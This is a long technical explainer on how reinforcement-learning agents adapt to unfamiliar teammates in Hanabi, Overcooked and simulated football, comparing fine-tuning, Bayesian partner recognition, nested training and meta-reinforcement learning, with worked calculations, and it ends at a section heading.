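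The plots show the average regret per game and the percentage of test games that ended with a perfect score of 25 for each hyperparameter value. All four hyperparameters clearly affected both measures.

The plots don't show which setting matters most. The original configuration should have the same regret in every plot for a pairing, but the IQL learner's regret is roughly 8 to 10 points a game in the thread plot and roughly 4 to 5 in the buffer plot. The researchers may have scored the two experiments after different numbers of games, which could explain the gap because average regret falls as a learner improves. Values within one plot are still comparable.

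### Fewer simultaneous games mean more updates per game

In this kind of program, playing and learning happen side by side. One part plays games and stores them, while another keeps drawing batches from the store and updating the network. Neither waits for the other, so the number of updates per game depends on their relative speeds. If N games run at once, each game takes L seconds, and the program makes u updates a second, then

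$$\text{updates per game} = \frac{u\,L}{N}$$

The original settings run 80 games on each of 80 threads, so N is 6,400. With these settings, off-belief training used each stored game four or five times before the game left the buffer. Each update uses 128 games, so 4.5 uses per game gives 4.5/128 = 0.035 updates per game, or about one every 28 games. If adaptation ran at the same rate, the learner's network would change only about 700 times in its first 20,000 games.

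Reducing the number of threads raises this figure. The table shows by how much if each thread still runs 80 games and nothing else about the program's speed changes:

| Threads | Games running at once | Updates per 1,000 games | Times the program uses each game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 12,800 | 18 | 2 |
| 80 | 6,400 | 35 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 3,200 | 70 | 9 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 141 | 18 |
| 10 | 800 | 281 | 36 |
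| 5 | 400 | 563 | 72 |

The real differences are probably smaller, because a computer that runs fewer games at once finishes each one sooner.

Adaptation improved as the number of threads fell from 80 to about 20, as expected if the learner had been making too few updates per game. It got worse again with 10 or 5 threads, and Nekoei and colleagues suggest this is because the buffer then holds less varied experience. A network that trains on the same game 72 times, as in the table, may also start to fit the details of that deal instead of the partner's habits. Nikishin and colleagues' heavily updated robot agent had a similar problem.

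The length of the warm-up may matter more than any of these four settings in the first few thousand games, but Nekoei and colleagues report no test that varied it. If the warm-up stayed at the usual 10,000 games, changing the threads, buffer, learning rate or batch size could not have improved a learner's play before it ended.

### Buffer size, learning rate and batch size

A full replay buffer discards its oldest games to make room for new ones. A small buffer therefore holds mostly recent games, which contain the situations that the learner's current play leads to. A large buffer holds more varied games, but many of them date from when the learner played worse. Because the partner is frozen, those old games are still accurate evidence of how it behaves, but they are less relevant to the learner's current play.

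Buffer size can't affect the start of adaptation. If each game adds one record, buffers for 20,000 and 150,000 games contain the same games until the smaller one is full. All the sizes tested are therefore equivalent for the first 20,000 games, and any benefit from a smaller buffer comes later.

With the Adam optimiser, which the benchmark used, a weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate in one update. The learning rates tested covered a 160-fold range, and the best was only 1.6 times the original, so the original was already close to the best available, at least with the other settings unchanged. Lower rates slowed adaptation, and Nekoei and colleagues suggest that the highest ones made the learner overshoot.

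Averaging over a larger batch of games makes each update less noisy but slower to compute. Because playing and learning run side by side, smaller batches can therefore mean more updates per game. This may partly explain why the IQL learner did better the smaller its batches were, but the researchers didn't report the number of updates, so it is hard to tell.

Of the values tested, the IQL learner did best with the smallest batch size and the off-belief learner with the smallest buffer, so even smaller values might have worked better.

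### From hundreds of thousands of games to tens of thousands

A rough calculation converts these differences in regret into games. Suppose the gap between the learner's score and 25 shrinks by a constant fraction with each game, from g₀ at the start towards a final value g₁. Over a long run of T games, the average regret is then

$$\bar{R} \approx g_1 + (g_0 - g_1)\,\frac{\tau}{T}$$

where τ is the number of games the learner needs to close about 63 per cent of the gap it will eventually close.

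The off-belief learner started about 15 points short of the maximum with its IQL partner, in runs of up to a million games. Its average regret ranged from about 3.5 points a game with the worst settings to about 2 with the best. If it always ended 1.5 points short of the maximum, the worst settings give

$$\tau = \frac{3.5 - 1.5}{15 - 1.5} \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 148{,}000$$

and the best give about 37,000. The best settings therefore made the learner about four times as fast as the worst. This probably overstates the benefit of tuning, since the original settings were not the worst ones tested, and some of the lower regret may reflect a better final score rather than faster learning.

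A fourfold speedup is useful in simulation, where it is easy to run many games, but adapting in 50 games would require a further 740-fold speedup. Nekoei and colleagues also conclude that their best fine-tuned agent falls short of a few-shot learner.

### Fine-tuning for 50 episodes in Overcooked

The Hanabi experiments tested tuning over very long runs, while *CooT* reports a test with only 50 episodes per partner. The researchers took an agent trained by hidden-utility self-play (HSP), which practises with partners that have different preferences, and fine-tuned it separately with each of nine unfamiliar partners. They used a multi-agent form of proximal policy optimisation, tried several learning rates, and updated either the whole network or only its action head, the final layer that produces action probabilities.

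| Learning rate | Average score, whole network updated | Average score, action head only |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 29.9 | 29.6 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 28.3 | 29.1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 22.1 | not reported |

A delivered soup earns 20 points, so the difference between 29.4 and 29.9 is about one extra soup in 50 episodes. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, the team delivered about 18 fewer soups than at 10⁻⁸. Higher rates, such as 10⁻⁴, consistently made training unstable.

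The comparison doesn't include the agent without fine-tuning, but the results at a learning rate of 10⁻⁸ are a good substitute. HSP's original training used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 50,000 times higher, so at 10⁻⁸ the network can hardly have changed in 50 episodes. The two versions at this rate should therefore play almost identically, even though they update different layers. But with one partner they scored 26.4 and 28.4, a difference that must be mostly chance. An improvement of half a point in the average over nine partners is therefore too small to distinguish from no improvement.

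*CooT*'s main comparison supports this reading. Across five kitchens, HSP averaged 56.2 without fine-tuning and 56.3 with it. The largest gain in any kitchen was 0.8 points, and the fine-tuned agent did slightly worse in two kitchens.

Updating only the action head did not solve the problem, even though it leaves most of what the agent knows about the task untouched. *CooT* describes it as often worse than updating the whole network, but the averages don't show a consistent difference. The action-head version did better at 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ and worse at 10⁻⁷.

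The best learning rate for updating the whole network was 10⁻⁸ with some partners, 10⁻⁷ with others and 10⁻⁶ with two. Using the best rate for each partner would have raised the average score to 30.7, only 0.8 points more than using 10⁻⁷ with everyone. Part of that gain comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores.

These experiments used a different game and learning algorithm from the Hanabi benchmark, so the scores are not comparable. In both, though, tuning could shorten a very long adaptation but didn't reduce it to a few dozen episodes.

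### A learning rate can't be both fast and reliable

A simple model shows why no learning rate works well with so little experience. Suppose the learner overestimates the value of a hint by e points, and the final scores it sees after giving the hint vary with a standard deviation of σ. It corrects its estimate after each try with learning rate α. After n tries, its expected squared error is

$$\text{error}^2 = (1-\alpha)^{2n}\,e^2 \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\left[1-(1-\alpha)^{2n}\right]\sigma^2$$

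The first term is what remains of the original mistake, and a higher learning rate removes it sooner. The second is the error caused by reacting to chance results, and a higher learning rate increases it. With an initial error of 5 points and a standard deviation of 10, which is realistic for a mismatched Hanabi pair, the typical error is:

| Learning rate | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
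|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

At a learning rate of 0.5, the learner ends up with a larger error than it started with. At 0.01, it eventually becomes accurate, but it has learned almost nothing after ten tries. The best constant rate for ten tries is about 0.1, which still leaves more than half of the original error.

Starting with a high learning rate and then lowering it would help, but ten noisy scores contain limited information about one hint. The other settings have similar trade-offs. More updates per game make better use of each game until the network starts to overfit, and larger batches reduce noise but leave time for fewer updates.

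Real learners have more information than this model allows, since they also use rewards within the game and apply what they learn in one position to others. How well they do this depends on what they already know about partners. The learning rate doesn't provide that knowledge and only determines how much the network updates after an unexpected result.

### Can researchers choose the settings beforehand?

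Searching for good settings also uses up games. Suppose a learner tries 20 combinations of settings with its new partner and plays 1,000 games with each. The search takes 20,000 games, far more than a few-shot learner is supposed to need. A person playing ten games a day would take five and a half years to play that many. If the program plays 10,000 warm-up games before its first update, none of the 20 learners would have changed after 1,000 games, so the search couldn't show which settings work better.

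Researchers can search for good hyperparameters in advance, with other partners, so the search doesn't use up any games with the new partner. Engineers normally choose settings this way, and there is evidence that it can work here.

In Hanabi, Nekoei and colleagues recommend about 20 threads and a learning rate of about 10⁻⁴ for both pairings. The best batch size and buffer size differed between the pairings, but both the learner and the partner changed, so it's unclear which caused the difference. If the best batch size depends mainly on how the learner was trained, researchers can find it in advance because they know their own learner, but they can't if it depends on the partner. Testing an IQL learner and an off-belief learner with the same partner would settle the question, but the tuning experiments didn't include that comparison.

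A more direct check with the Overcooked scores is to set aside one of the nine partners, find the learning rate for updating the whole network that works best with the other eight, and use it with the ninth. The best rate is 10⁻⁷ whichever partner is set aside, and the average score over all nine is 29.9. Choosing the rate in advance works about as well as one could hope, but it gains only half a point over a network that hardly changes.

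Choosing hyperparameters in advance avoids the need to search for them with each new partner, but it doesn't remove the limit on what tuning can achieve. The settings are the same for every new partner, so they contain no information about which code a particular partner uses.

Settings tuned on one task may also fail to carry over to another. *CooT* tested whether poor settings were to blame for an agent called HSP-meta doing worse than plain HSP. HSP-meta adapts without changing its weights. An extra network, the encoder, condenses recent episodes into a short list of numbers, which the agent's policy takes as an additional input. The paper compared seven versions trained in the Coordination Ring kitchen: the original, and six that each changed either the learning rate, the number of encoder layers or the width of those layers. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ worked best, and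 the paper then tested that version in all five kitchens.

| Kitchen | Original settings | Settings tuned on Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 29.84 | 37.90 |
| Coordination Ring with several recipes | 30.21 | 5.74 |
| Counter Circuit | 3.28 | 2.44 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 113.16 | 122.40 |
| Bothway Coordination | 20.44 | 19.52 |
| Reported overall average | 40.19 | 37.60 |

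The tuned version scored 27 per cent higher in the kitchen where the researchers had tuned it, but its overall score fell. Even in that kitchen it scored below plain HSP's 41.10, though plain HSP's scores varied a lot between training runs, so the two may be equally good there.

The fall in the overall average doesn't show that the tuned settings are worse in general. Nearly all of it comes from the kitchen with several recipes, where the tuned version's three training runs had a mean score of 5.74 and a standard deviation of 11.80. The original scores for the five kitchens also average 39.4, not the reported 40.19, which makes the fall smaller. The experiment does show that a clear gain in one kitchen didn't carry over reliably to the others. However, it tested a change of kitchen, and a change of partner within one kitchen may be less disruptive.

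### How thorough was the search?

In their Hanabi experiments, Nekoei and colleagues tested seven thread counts, four buffer sizes, six learning rates and eight batch sizes. They present each setting separately and seem to have varied one at a time, leaving the others at their original values. That makes 22 different configurations for each pairing, counting the original once. A full search of the same values would cover 7 × 4 × 6 × 8 = 1,344 combinations, and they don't report any joint search.

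Testing one setting at a time can miss good combinations because the settings interact. Going from 80 threads to 20 may give the learner up to four times as many updates per game, and raising the learning rate to 10⁻⁴ makes each update 1.6 times as large. Together, these changes could move the weights more than six times as far per game. That might work much better than either change alone, or it might be too much, in which case the best learning rate with 20 threads would be lower than 10⁻⁴.

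The gains from tuning the four settings are unlikely to multiply, because the number of threads, the learning rate and the batch size all partly determine how far the weights move per game. Once adjusting one of them has corrected a learner that changes too slowly, adjusting the others helps less. If the gains did multiply, tuning all four together might bring adaptation down to hundreds of games. Testing whether they do would require a joint search.

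Besides the warm-up, the search left out other settings that could affect how quickly the learner adapts, such as how often it explores and how many moves ahead its value targets reach. The researchers say they also investigated architecture choices, but they report tuning results only for the four settings above. Each result comes from a single pairing, so different values might work better for another IQL learner or another off-belief partner.

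In the programs researchers have tried, tuning has not cut adaptation below thousands of games, but no theorem rules out a combination of settings that would let one of these networks adapt in a few dozen. The most informative next test would start updating the weights after the first few games instead of waiting for a warm-up, tune the settings jointly on one group of partners, and measure adaptation over the first hundred games with a different group.

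## How few episodes would suffice if the agent only had to recognise its partner?

Fine-tuning makes the learner search for a good way to play with each new partner. An agent could instead learn beforehand to play with many kinds of partner, called types, and use its first games with a stranger only to identify the stranger's type. For each type, the agent's library holds a model of how that type moves and a policy that plays well with it. If the stranger closely matches a type in the library, about one game of Hanabi can be enough to recognise it.

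### Updating beliefs after each move

Before the first game, the agent gives each type k a probability P(k). When the partner makes move a in situation s, the agent updates that probability by Bayes' rule:

$$P(k \mid a, s) = \frac{P(a \mid k, s)\,P(k)}{\sum_{j} P(a \mid j, s)\,P(j)}$$

A type becomes more probable if it predicted the partner's move better than the types in the library did on average. The agent updates these probabilities after every move and plays the policy for the most probable type.

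Suppose the library holds 16 equally likely types. To keep the arithmetic simple, each of the partner's moves has only two possible outcomes, A and B. The partner's true type gives A a probability of 0.6, and each of the 15 rivals gives it 0.3. If the partner's first move is A, the probability of the true type rises from 1/16, or 0.063, to

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 15 \times 0.3} = 0.118$$

If the first move is B, it falls to 0.037.

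The long run is easier to follow in odds. Each A multiplies the odds on the true type by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each B multiplies them by 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the average gain per move is

$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.3} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.7} \approx 0.19$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The odds start at 1 to 15. To reach 19 to 1 against all the rivals together, they must grow by a factor of 19 × 15 = 285, and ln 285 is 5.65. At 0.19 nats a move, that takes about 30 moves. A Hanabi partner makes about 32 moves in a full game, so one game provides roughly enough evidence.

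Thirty moves is an average, and an unlucky run of moves can delay recognition. The chance that the odds are 19 to 1 or better is 58 per cent after 30 moves, 88 per cent after 60 and 98 per cent after 100. Reliable recognition therefore takes about three games.

The evidence needed to recognise the partner grows only with the logarithm of the number of types in the library. With the same probabilities, a thousand types would take about 51 moves and a million about 87.

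The Hanabi learners in the 2023 benchmark were still improving after 20,000 games, in which their partners made about 650,000 moves. These learners had to discover how to play with the partner, whereas the agent in this example only has to choose among 16 policies it already has.

### Watching moves instead of scores

An experiment in simulated football shows why the partner's moves are useful evidence. *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2017) tested an agent called PLASTIC, which had to work with one teammate to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. The teammate came from one of seven teams written by outside programmers, six of which had played in the 2013 RoboCup competition. PLASTIC had a policy for each team but wasn't told which team it had joined.

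After five episodes, PLASTIC ranked the correct team first 90 per cent of the time. Within 25 episodes, it scored as often as an agent that knew the correct team from the start. The researchers also tested an agent with the same seven policies that ignored how its teammate moved. It tried the policies in turn and recorded how often each led to a goal. It needed about 10,000 episodes to reach its final scoring rate of 42 per cent.

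Both agents had the same library, so the library alone didn't make adaptation quick. The second agent learned only whether each episode ended in a goal, which depends heavily on luck. By the standard formula for comparing two scoring rates, it takes about 2,350 episodes with each policy to tell one that scores 42 per cent of the time from one that scores 38 per cent. The teammate's movements give evidence at every step, whether or not the shot goes in.

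PLASTIC's speed depended on the 100,000 episodes it had already collected with each of the seven teams, or 700,000 altogether. Recognition still requires experience, but the agent can gather it before meeting the partner and reuse it with every later partner of the same type.

PLASTIC also updated its beliefs more cautiously than Bayes' rule does. If a type's model gives a move no chance and the partner then makes it, Bayes' rule sets that type's probability to zero for good. A model learned from past play will occasionally make such a mistake even if it is right about nearly everything else. Barrett and colleagues therefore used the update

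$$P(k) \;\propto\; \big[\,1 - \eta\,\big(1 - P(a \mid k, s)\big)\big]\;P(k)$$

where η is at most 0.5. With η = 0.1, their setting for football, a move that a type's model ruled out costs the type only 10 per cent of its weight.

This caution slows recognition. In the example with 16 types, the update would need about 120 moves with η = 0.5 and 870 with η = 0.1, compared with 30 for Bayes' rule. In football, where an episode can last 500 steps, the delay hardly matters. In Hanabi, 870 of the partner's moves would take about 27 games.

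An agent with a limited view can't always see what its partner does. In *RecBayes*, Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise known teams from the agent's own partial observations, without access to its teammates' actions. Their method worked in grid worlds with up to 970,200 states, but they didn't try it with entirely new teammates.

### Recognising partners in Hanabi

In Hanabi, what a move reveals about a partner's type depends on the agent's own cards, which it can't see. A hint of "red" suggests one type if the red card is playable and another if it is useless. *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts, 2022) describes an agent that alternates between guessing its hand and guessing its partner's type. On each turn, the agent samples a hand it might be holding, given the partner's last move and its current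 guess about the partner's type. It then samples a type, given that hand. It plays the policy for the type it has guessed most often so far, and drops any type that would almost never have made the last move.

The library contained seven Hanabi players. Two came from separate runs of MAPPO, a multi-agent form of proximal policy optimisation. One was a Q-learning agent called Rainbow, and the other four were hand-written programs. Zand and colleagues assumed that the best response to each player is a copy of it.

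When the partner was one of these seven, the agent averaged 18.1 points in their first game. The players averaged 19.7 with copies of themselves and only 7.8 across all pairings in the library. The researchers saw no need to test the agent over several games, because its first-game scores were already close to the self-play scores.

They then removed the partner from the library, leaving the agent with the other six. They measured its score in the first, second and fifth games. Once a game ended with a score above zero, the agent kept that game's final choice of policy for all later games.

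| Partner | In library, first game | Not in library, first game | After 1 game | After 4 games | Best remaining policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, run 1 | 23.0 | 10.4 | 12.8 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| MAPPO, run 2 | 21.7 | 11.9 | 13.8 | 14.9 | 15.7 |
| Rainbow | 20.0 | 11.4 | 13.5 | 14.2 | 16.3 |
| Holmesbot | 13.8 | 13.3 | 16.5 | 17.3 | 17.5 |
| Valuebot | 16.1 | 14.3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| Iggi | 16.1 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 13.2 |
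| Piers | 16.4 | 9.9 | 10.9 | 11.4 | 12.8 |
| Average | 18.1 | 11.6 | 13.6 | 14.4 | 15.6 |

The last column shows what the agent would score if it always played the library policy that best suits its partner. In four games, the agent closed about 70 per cent of the gap between the first-game average and this limit. Fine-tuning took tens of thousands of games for most of its improvement, but learners eventually scored between 22 and 24 points with the benchmark's more diverse partners. Recognition is much faster, but more games can't take the agent beyond the best policy in its library.

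The agent did worse with Holmesbot when its library included Holmesbot than it did after four games when the library left Holmesbot out. It recognised Holmesbot correctly but then played as a copy of it, and Holmesbot scores only 15.8 with a copy of itself, compared with 17.5 with Valuebot. A library should pair each type with a response trained for it rather than assume that a copy is best.

The rule for later games also wastes evidence. A poorly chosen policy can still score a few points, and the agent then keeps it. With Iggi, four games added only one point and left the agent two points below the limit. An agent that kept updating its beliefs from one game to the next would probably get closer.

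### Grouping similar partners

Training a separate response for every known partner takes a lot of computation, and an agent may do better with a few responses, each suited to a group of partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, a method that forms these groups automatically. A network compresses a stretch of recorded play into a short list of numbers and predicts the player's next actions from it. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts these lists into K groups. The researchers train one agent with simulated partners from each group and tell it which group the partner belongs to.

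With a real stranger, the agent has to infer the group. It gives each group c a weight and updates the weights after every move by the fixed-share rule:

$$\tilde w_c = \frac{w_c\;p_c(a)^{\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\;p_j(a)^{\eta}}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here p_c(a) is the probability of the partner's move under group c. With η = 1, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second step takes a small share α of the total weight and divides it equally among the groups, so no group's weight falls below α/K.

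This minimum weight matters when a partner changes its behaviour. Suppose the partner plays like one type for 100 moves and then switches to another, and each move carries 0.19 nats of evidence as before. With Bayes' rule alone, it takes about 100 more moves to cancel the evidence against the new type from the first 100. With 16 types and α = 0.01, the new type's weight never falls below 1 in 1,600, so it needs only about 38 moves to match the old type's weight.

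The TALENTS paper tested this in Overcooked by replacing the partner halfway through an episode. A version of the agent without the sharing step failed to update its belief and scored lower in the second half.

Over whole episodes with twelve unfamiliar partners, the results depended on the kitchen. In an open kitchen, TALENTS scored 842 and a single agent trained with the same practice partners scored 470. In a ring-shaped kitchen, TALENTS scored 648 and the single agent 640. In Forced Coordination, where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, the single agent scored 79 and TALENTS 57. The researchers suggest that TALENTS got too little reward to learn from in that kitchen because many of its simulated partners were weak. In a study with 119 people, TALENTS achieved higher team scores than either of the two agents they compared it with.

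Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, group partners by how well they play together and train a specialist for each group. They measure similarity by dividing two agents' cross-play score by their self-play score, so agents that score 24 with themselves and 12 with each other have a similarity of 0.5. This is a good way to group them, because the same response will probably work with partners who play well together, even if their movements look different.

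The agent chooses a specialist by predicting what the partner intends to do next, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish. One network is trained to make this prediction on all the groups, and each group also has its own network. The agent picks the specialist for the group whose network makes predictions closest to those of the general network. It starts every episode with a random specialist because it needs to watch the partner for a while before choosing.

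This agent equalled or beat a single agent trained with all the partners in six of seven Overcooked kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks had a limited view. In the one kitchen where Ni and colleagues varied the number of training partners, from 5 to 75, the selecting agent also gained more from a larger pool. They saw the same pattern in a small signalling game, where one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals to tell the other which it was. As training included more codes for matching signals to numbers, the single agent learned cautious play that suited no partner very well, while the selecting agent kept adapting.

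### How recognition goes wrong

Bayes' rule compares the types in the library only with one another, and their probabilities always add up to 1. If the partner matches none of them, the agent can become almost certain of whichever type fits best. The agent's response to that type may work poorly with the actual partner. For example, a partner might resemble one type in nearly every move but use "red" to mean something else, and the agent would confidently misread the hints that matter most.

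*CooT* tested its version of PLASTIC with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked's Coordination Ring kitchen. That version scored 19.4, about half the 38.3 scored by the paper's own agent, which adapts by reading a record of recent play. This result comes from one kitchen and one library, built by researchers promoting a different method. But it fits their explanation that a fixed set of responses is too restrictive when partners behave unlike those in the library.

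The partner doesn't have to be in the library if it is similar enough to something that is. Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC in a game where four agents surround a moving target on a grid. Its library held four hand-written behaviours, and its teammates came from 29 teams written by students. The team caught the target 13.4 times in 500 steps with PLASTIC, compared with 10.0 when the agent copied the student agent it had replaced. However, players in this game can see one another and don't need a private code, so an imperfect match does less harm than it would in Hanabi.

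The theory behind TALENTS doesn't remove this problem. Its designers say that, with a truly new partner, the fixed-share rule guarantees play as good as the response to the most similar known strategy. But the mathematical bound is on errors in predicting the partner's moves, and good predictions don't guarantee a good score. *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) adds further learning to PLASTIC so that the agent can adjust to teams unlike any in its library.

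Recognition is also slow when two types behave alike. If one rival in the 16-type example gave outcome A a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.3, each move would provide only 0.005 nats of evidence against it. Reaching odds of 19 to 1 against that rival alone would take about 580 moves, or 18 games. Confusing similar partners usually does little harm, because they need similar responses. Zand and colleagues' agent sometimes confused Holmesbot with Valuebot, but it nearly always scored above zero in those games.

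Confusing two partner types hurts the team when they differ only in a rare but important situation. Suppose they differ only in how they use the last hint token when the team has one life left, and this comes up in one game out of ten. No other move helps the agent tell them apart. After 20 games, there is still a 12 per cent chance that the situation has never arisen, in which case the agent will have to guess when it first does.

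An agent can fail to tell different types of partner apart if it describes their behaviour too coarsely. Ni and colleagues' agent normally distinguished 44 intentions. It scored slightly lower when they cut the list to 11 or 6, and they explain that a coarser list makes the agent more likely to confuse different strategies.

Instead of waiting for evidence, an agent can test its partner, but the test may cost more than the answer is worth. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give an extreme example. Alice and Bob play the same small game over and over, with these payoffs for the team:

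| | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 | Bob plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One type of Bob plays 1 for as long as Alice does, but plays safe for ever if she plays 2 even once. The other type does the same with 1 and 2 reversed. Alice learns which Bob she has from her first move, but if she guesses wrong, the team earns 1 instead of 2 in every later round. The best she can do is toss a coin, for a long-run average of 1.5. Her library contains the right type and she identifies it after one move, but by then it may be too late to use the information.

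### No method can learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner

The library methods mostly assume that the partner doesn't learn. The teammates in Barrett and colleagues' experiments, for example, responded to PLASTIC's latest actions but never changed their strategy. A partner who learns may behave differently because of what the agent did several games ago.

Loftin and Oliehoek prove that this can make any learning method fail, even if the partner always forgives mistakes. In their setting, Alice and Bob repeat a simple game forever. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy. She compares her long-run average payoff with what she would have earned by playing the best of a few fixed strategies from the start. Bob must be "open-ended", which means that if Alice switches to one of those strategies for good, that strategy earns the same long-run average whenever she switches and whatever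 she did before. This excludes the unforgiving Bobs of the previous example.

Their proof uses a version of the lever game with N levers that all pay 1. For any learning method Alice might use, there is an open-ended Bob with whom her average falls short of the best lever's by at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right]^2$$

where δ can be as small as one likes. With ten levers the shortfall is about 0.32 per round, and with very many levers it approaches 0.5.

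The proof constructs Bob to exploit Alice's method. If she eventually settles on one lever, Bob pulls levers at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on he would copy her if she pulled one particular lever, the one she was least likely to settle on. She will probably never find out, and will earn a reward in 1 round in 10 instead of every round. If she never settles, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with each lever and pulls at random for at least that long. He would match her if she stayed longer, but she nearly always leaves first. Combining these strategies handles methods that might do either.

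The theorem doesn't apply to partners whose behaviour settles within a fixed time, which Loftin and Oliehoek call "flexible". With these partners, existing methods do as well in the long run as the best fixed strategy. The frozen partners in the Hanabi benchmark are flexible because they start each game with no memory of earlier ones, so the theorem can't explain why the benchmark's learners needed so many games.

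Some ordinary learners are inflexible, though. In fictitious play, a simple learning method, Bob responds to how often Alice has made each choice. If she has played 1 for a thousand rounds and then changes to 2, he won't follow until she has played 2 over a thousand times. If she tries 2 for only 500 rounds, she will wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

The theorem concerns the worst case and does not rule out learning with realistic partners, who have no reason to design their strategies to frustrate Alice's. For methods that are not guaranteed to settle, the proof also uses strategies that no computer could carry out. It is still unknown whether some learning program could succeed with every open-ended partner that a computer can run.

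### Training with partners who adapt

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest limiting how deeply the partner reasons. A level-0 player follows a fixed strategy, a level-1 player adapts to level-0 players, and a level-2 player adapts to level-1 players. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) turn this into a training procedure. They write several fixed level-0 policies by hand, train level-1 partners with those policies, freeze the partners, and train the final agent with the frozen partners. A frozen partner still adapts during play because its network takes the interaction history as input.

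The test used an Overcooked kitchen where both cooks have to contribute to the same salad, with three salads to choose from. Each round lasted five episodes. The table shows how often teams succeeded with new level-1 partners, for six networks that infer the partner's behaviour from recent play.

| Network | Trained with fixed partners | Trained with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
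| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMx | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| NestRL's own | 63% | 82% |

Every network did better after training with adaptive partners, and three of them did better than NestRL's own network. The choice of training partners therefore seems to matter more than the design of the network. However, the new partners were trained in the same way as the old ones, with only the random seeds changed, so this is a fairly easy test.

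Biswas and colleagues also compared NestRL with PACE in a study with 25 people. NestRL delivered a salad in 80 per cent of episodes and PACE in 52 per cent. NestRL's success rate rose over the five episodes of a round, while PACE's stayed flat. This is better evidence than the results with simulated partners, because people don't necessarily fit the hierarchy of levels.

Level-1 partners had trained with cooks who never changed their plans, so they learned to wait and see which salad the other cook was making. The final agent learned to take the lead with them. It committed to a salad first in 80 per cent of episodes, and its partner followed in 84 per cent of those. When the partner recognised the agent's choice and followed it, the agent did not need to recognise the partner's preference.

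Leading doesn't work if the partner can't make the chosen salad. When Biswas and colleagues limited each partner to certain salads, the agent learned to pick up one ingredient and watch the reaction. Partners who could use it fetched the matching ingredient after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for the others. If the ingredient was wrong, the agent changed to a suitable salad 61 per cent of the time. The team succeeded in 21 per cent of the episodes in which the agent changed and in none of those in which it didn't. A wrong first test therefore used up nearly the whole episode, although the team could start afresh in the next one.

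Biswas and colleagues prove that nested training can't produce private codes if a single policy can play perfectly with every training partner by reacting to what it sees. No such policy exists when the agent has to lose points to find out who its partner is, as in the game with the unforgiving Bobs. In practice, they found that nested training made agents depend far less on private codes. Agents trained together by IPPO succeeded every time with their training partners but 19 per cent of the time with others, while the nested agents' success rates fell by 5 to 28 percentage points with other partners.

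An agent that has learned to lead may have trouble with a partner that also insists on leading. The agent would need to recognise such a partner early enough to give way, but Biswas and colleagues did not model partners above level 1.

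## Can agents be trained to adapt within a few episodes?

An agent that recognises partners by type is limited to the responses in its library. Meta-reinforcement learning instead trains one network with many partners and rewards it for playing well over several games with each. The network learns for itself which parts of a partner's behaviour matter and how to respond. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it adapts to a new partner using only its record of their past games. Researchers call this in-context adaptation.

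The evidence conflicts on whether agents can be trained to adapt within a few episodes. *CooT* reports that its agent improved with unfamiliar partners within 15 episodes of Overcooked. But *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that closely related methods produced almost no improvement across 100 episodes.

### Rewarding the agent for later games

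In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries to maximise its return from a single episode and usually starts each episode with an empty memory. It gains nothing from studying a partner it is about to forget. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent plays N episodes in a row with the same partner, keeps its memory throughout, and tries to maximise the total:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{k}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_n} r_{n,t}\right]$$

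Here θ is the network's weights, k is a partner drawn at random from the training pool, T_n is the length of episode n, and r_{n,t} is the reward at step t of that episode. The agent chooses each action based on what it sees now and its record of all the episodes so far with this partner.

The number of episodes determines whether it pays to find out about the partner. Suppose the partner will serve only one of nine dishes, and the agent can make one dish per episode. Over five episodes, three strategies would do as follows:

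| Strategy | Expected successes in five episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always make the same dish | 5/9 = 0.56 | 11% |
| Try a different dish each time until one works, then repeat it | (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/9 = 1.67 | 33% |
| Watch the partner for one episode, then make the right dish | 4 | 80% |

If only one episode counted, watching would earn no reward and the other two strategies would each succeed 11 per cent of the time. An agent trained on single episodes would therefore never learn to watch.

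### PACE: a bonus for identifying the partner

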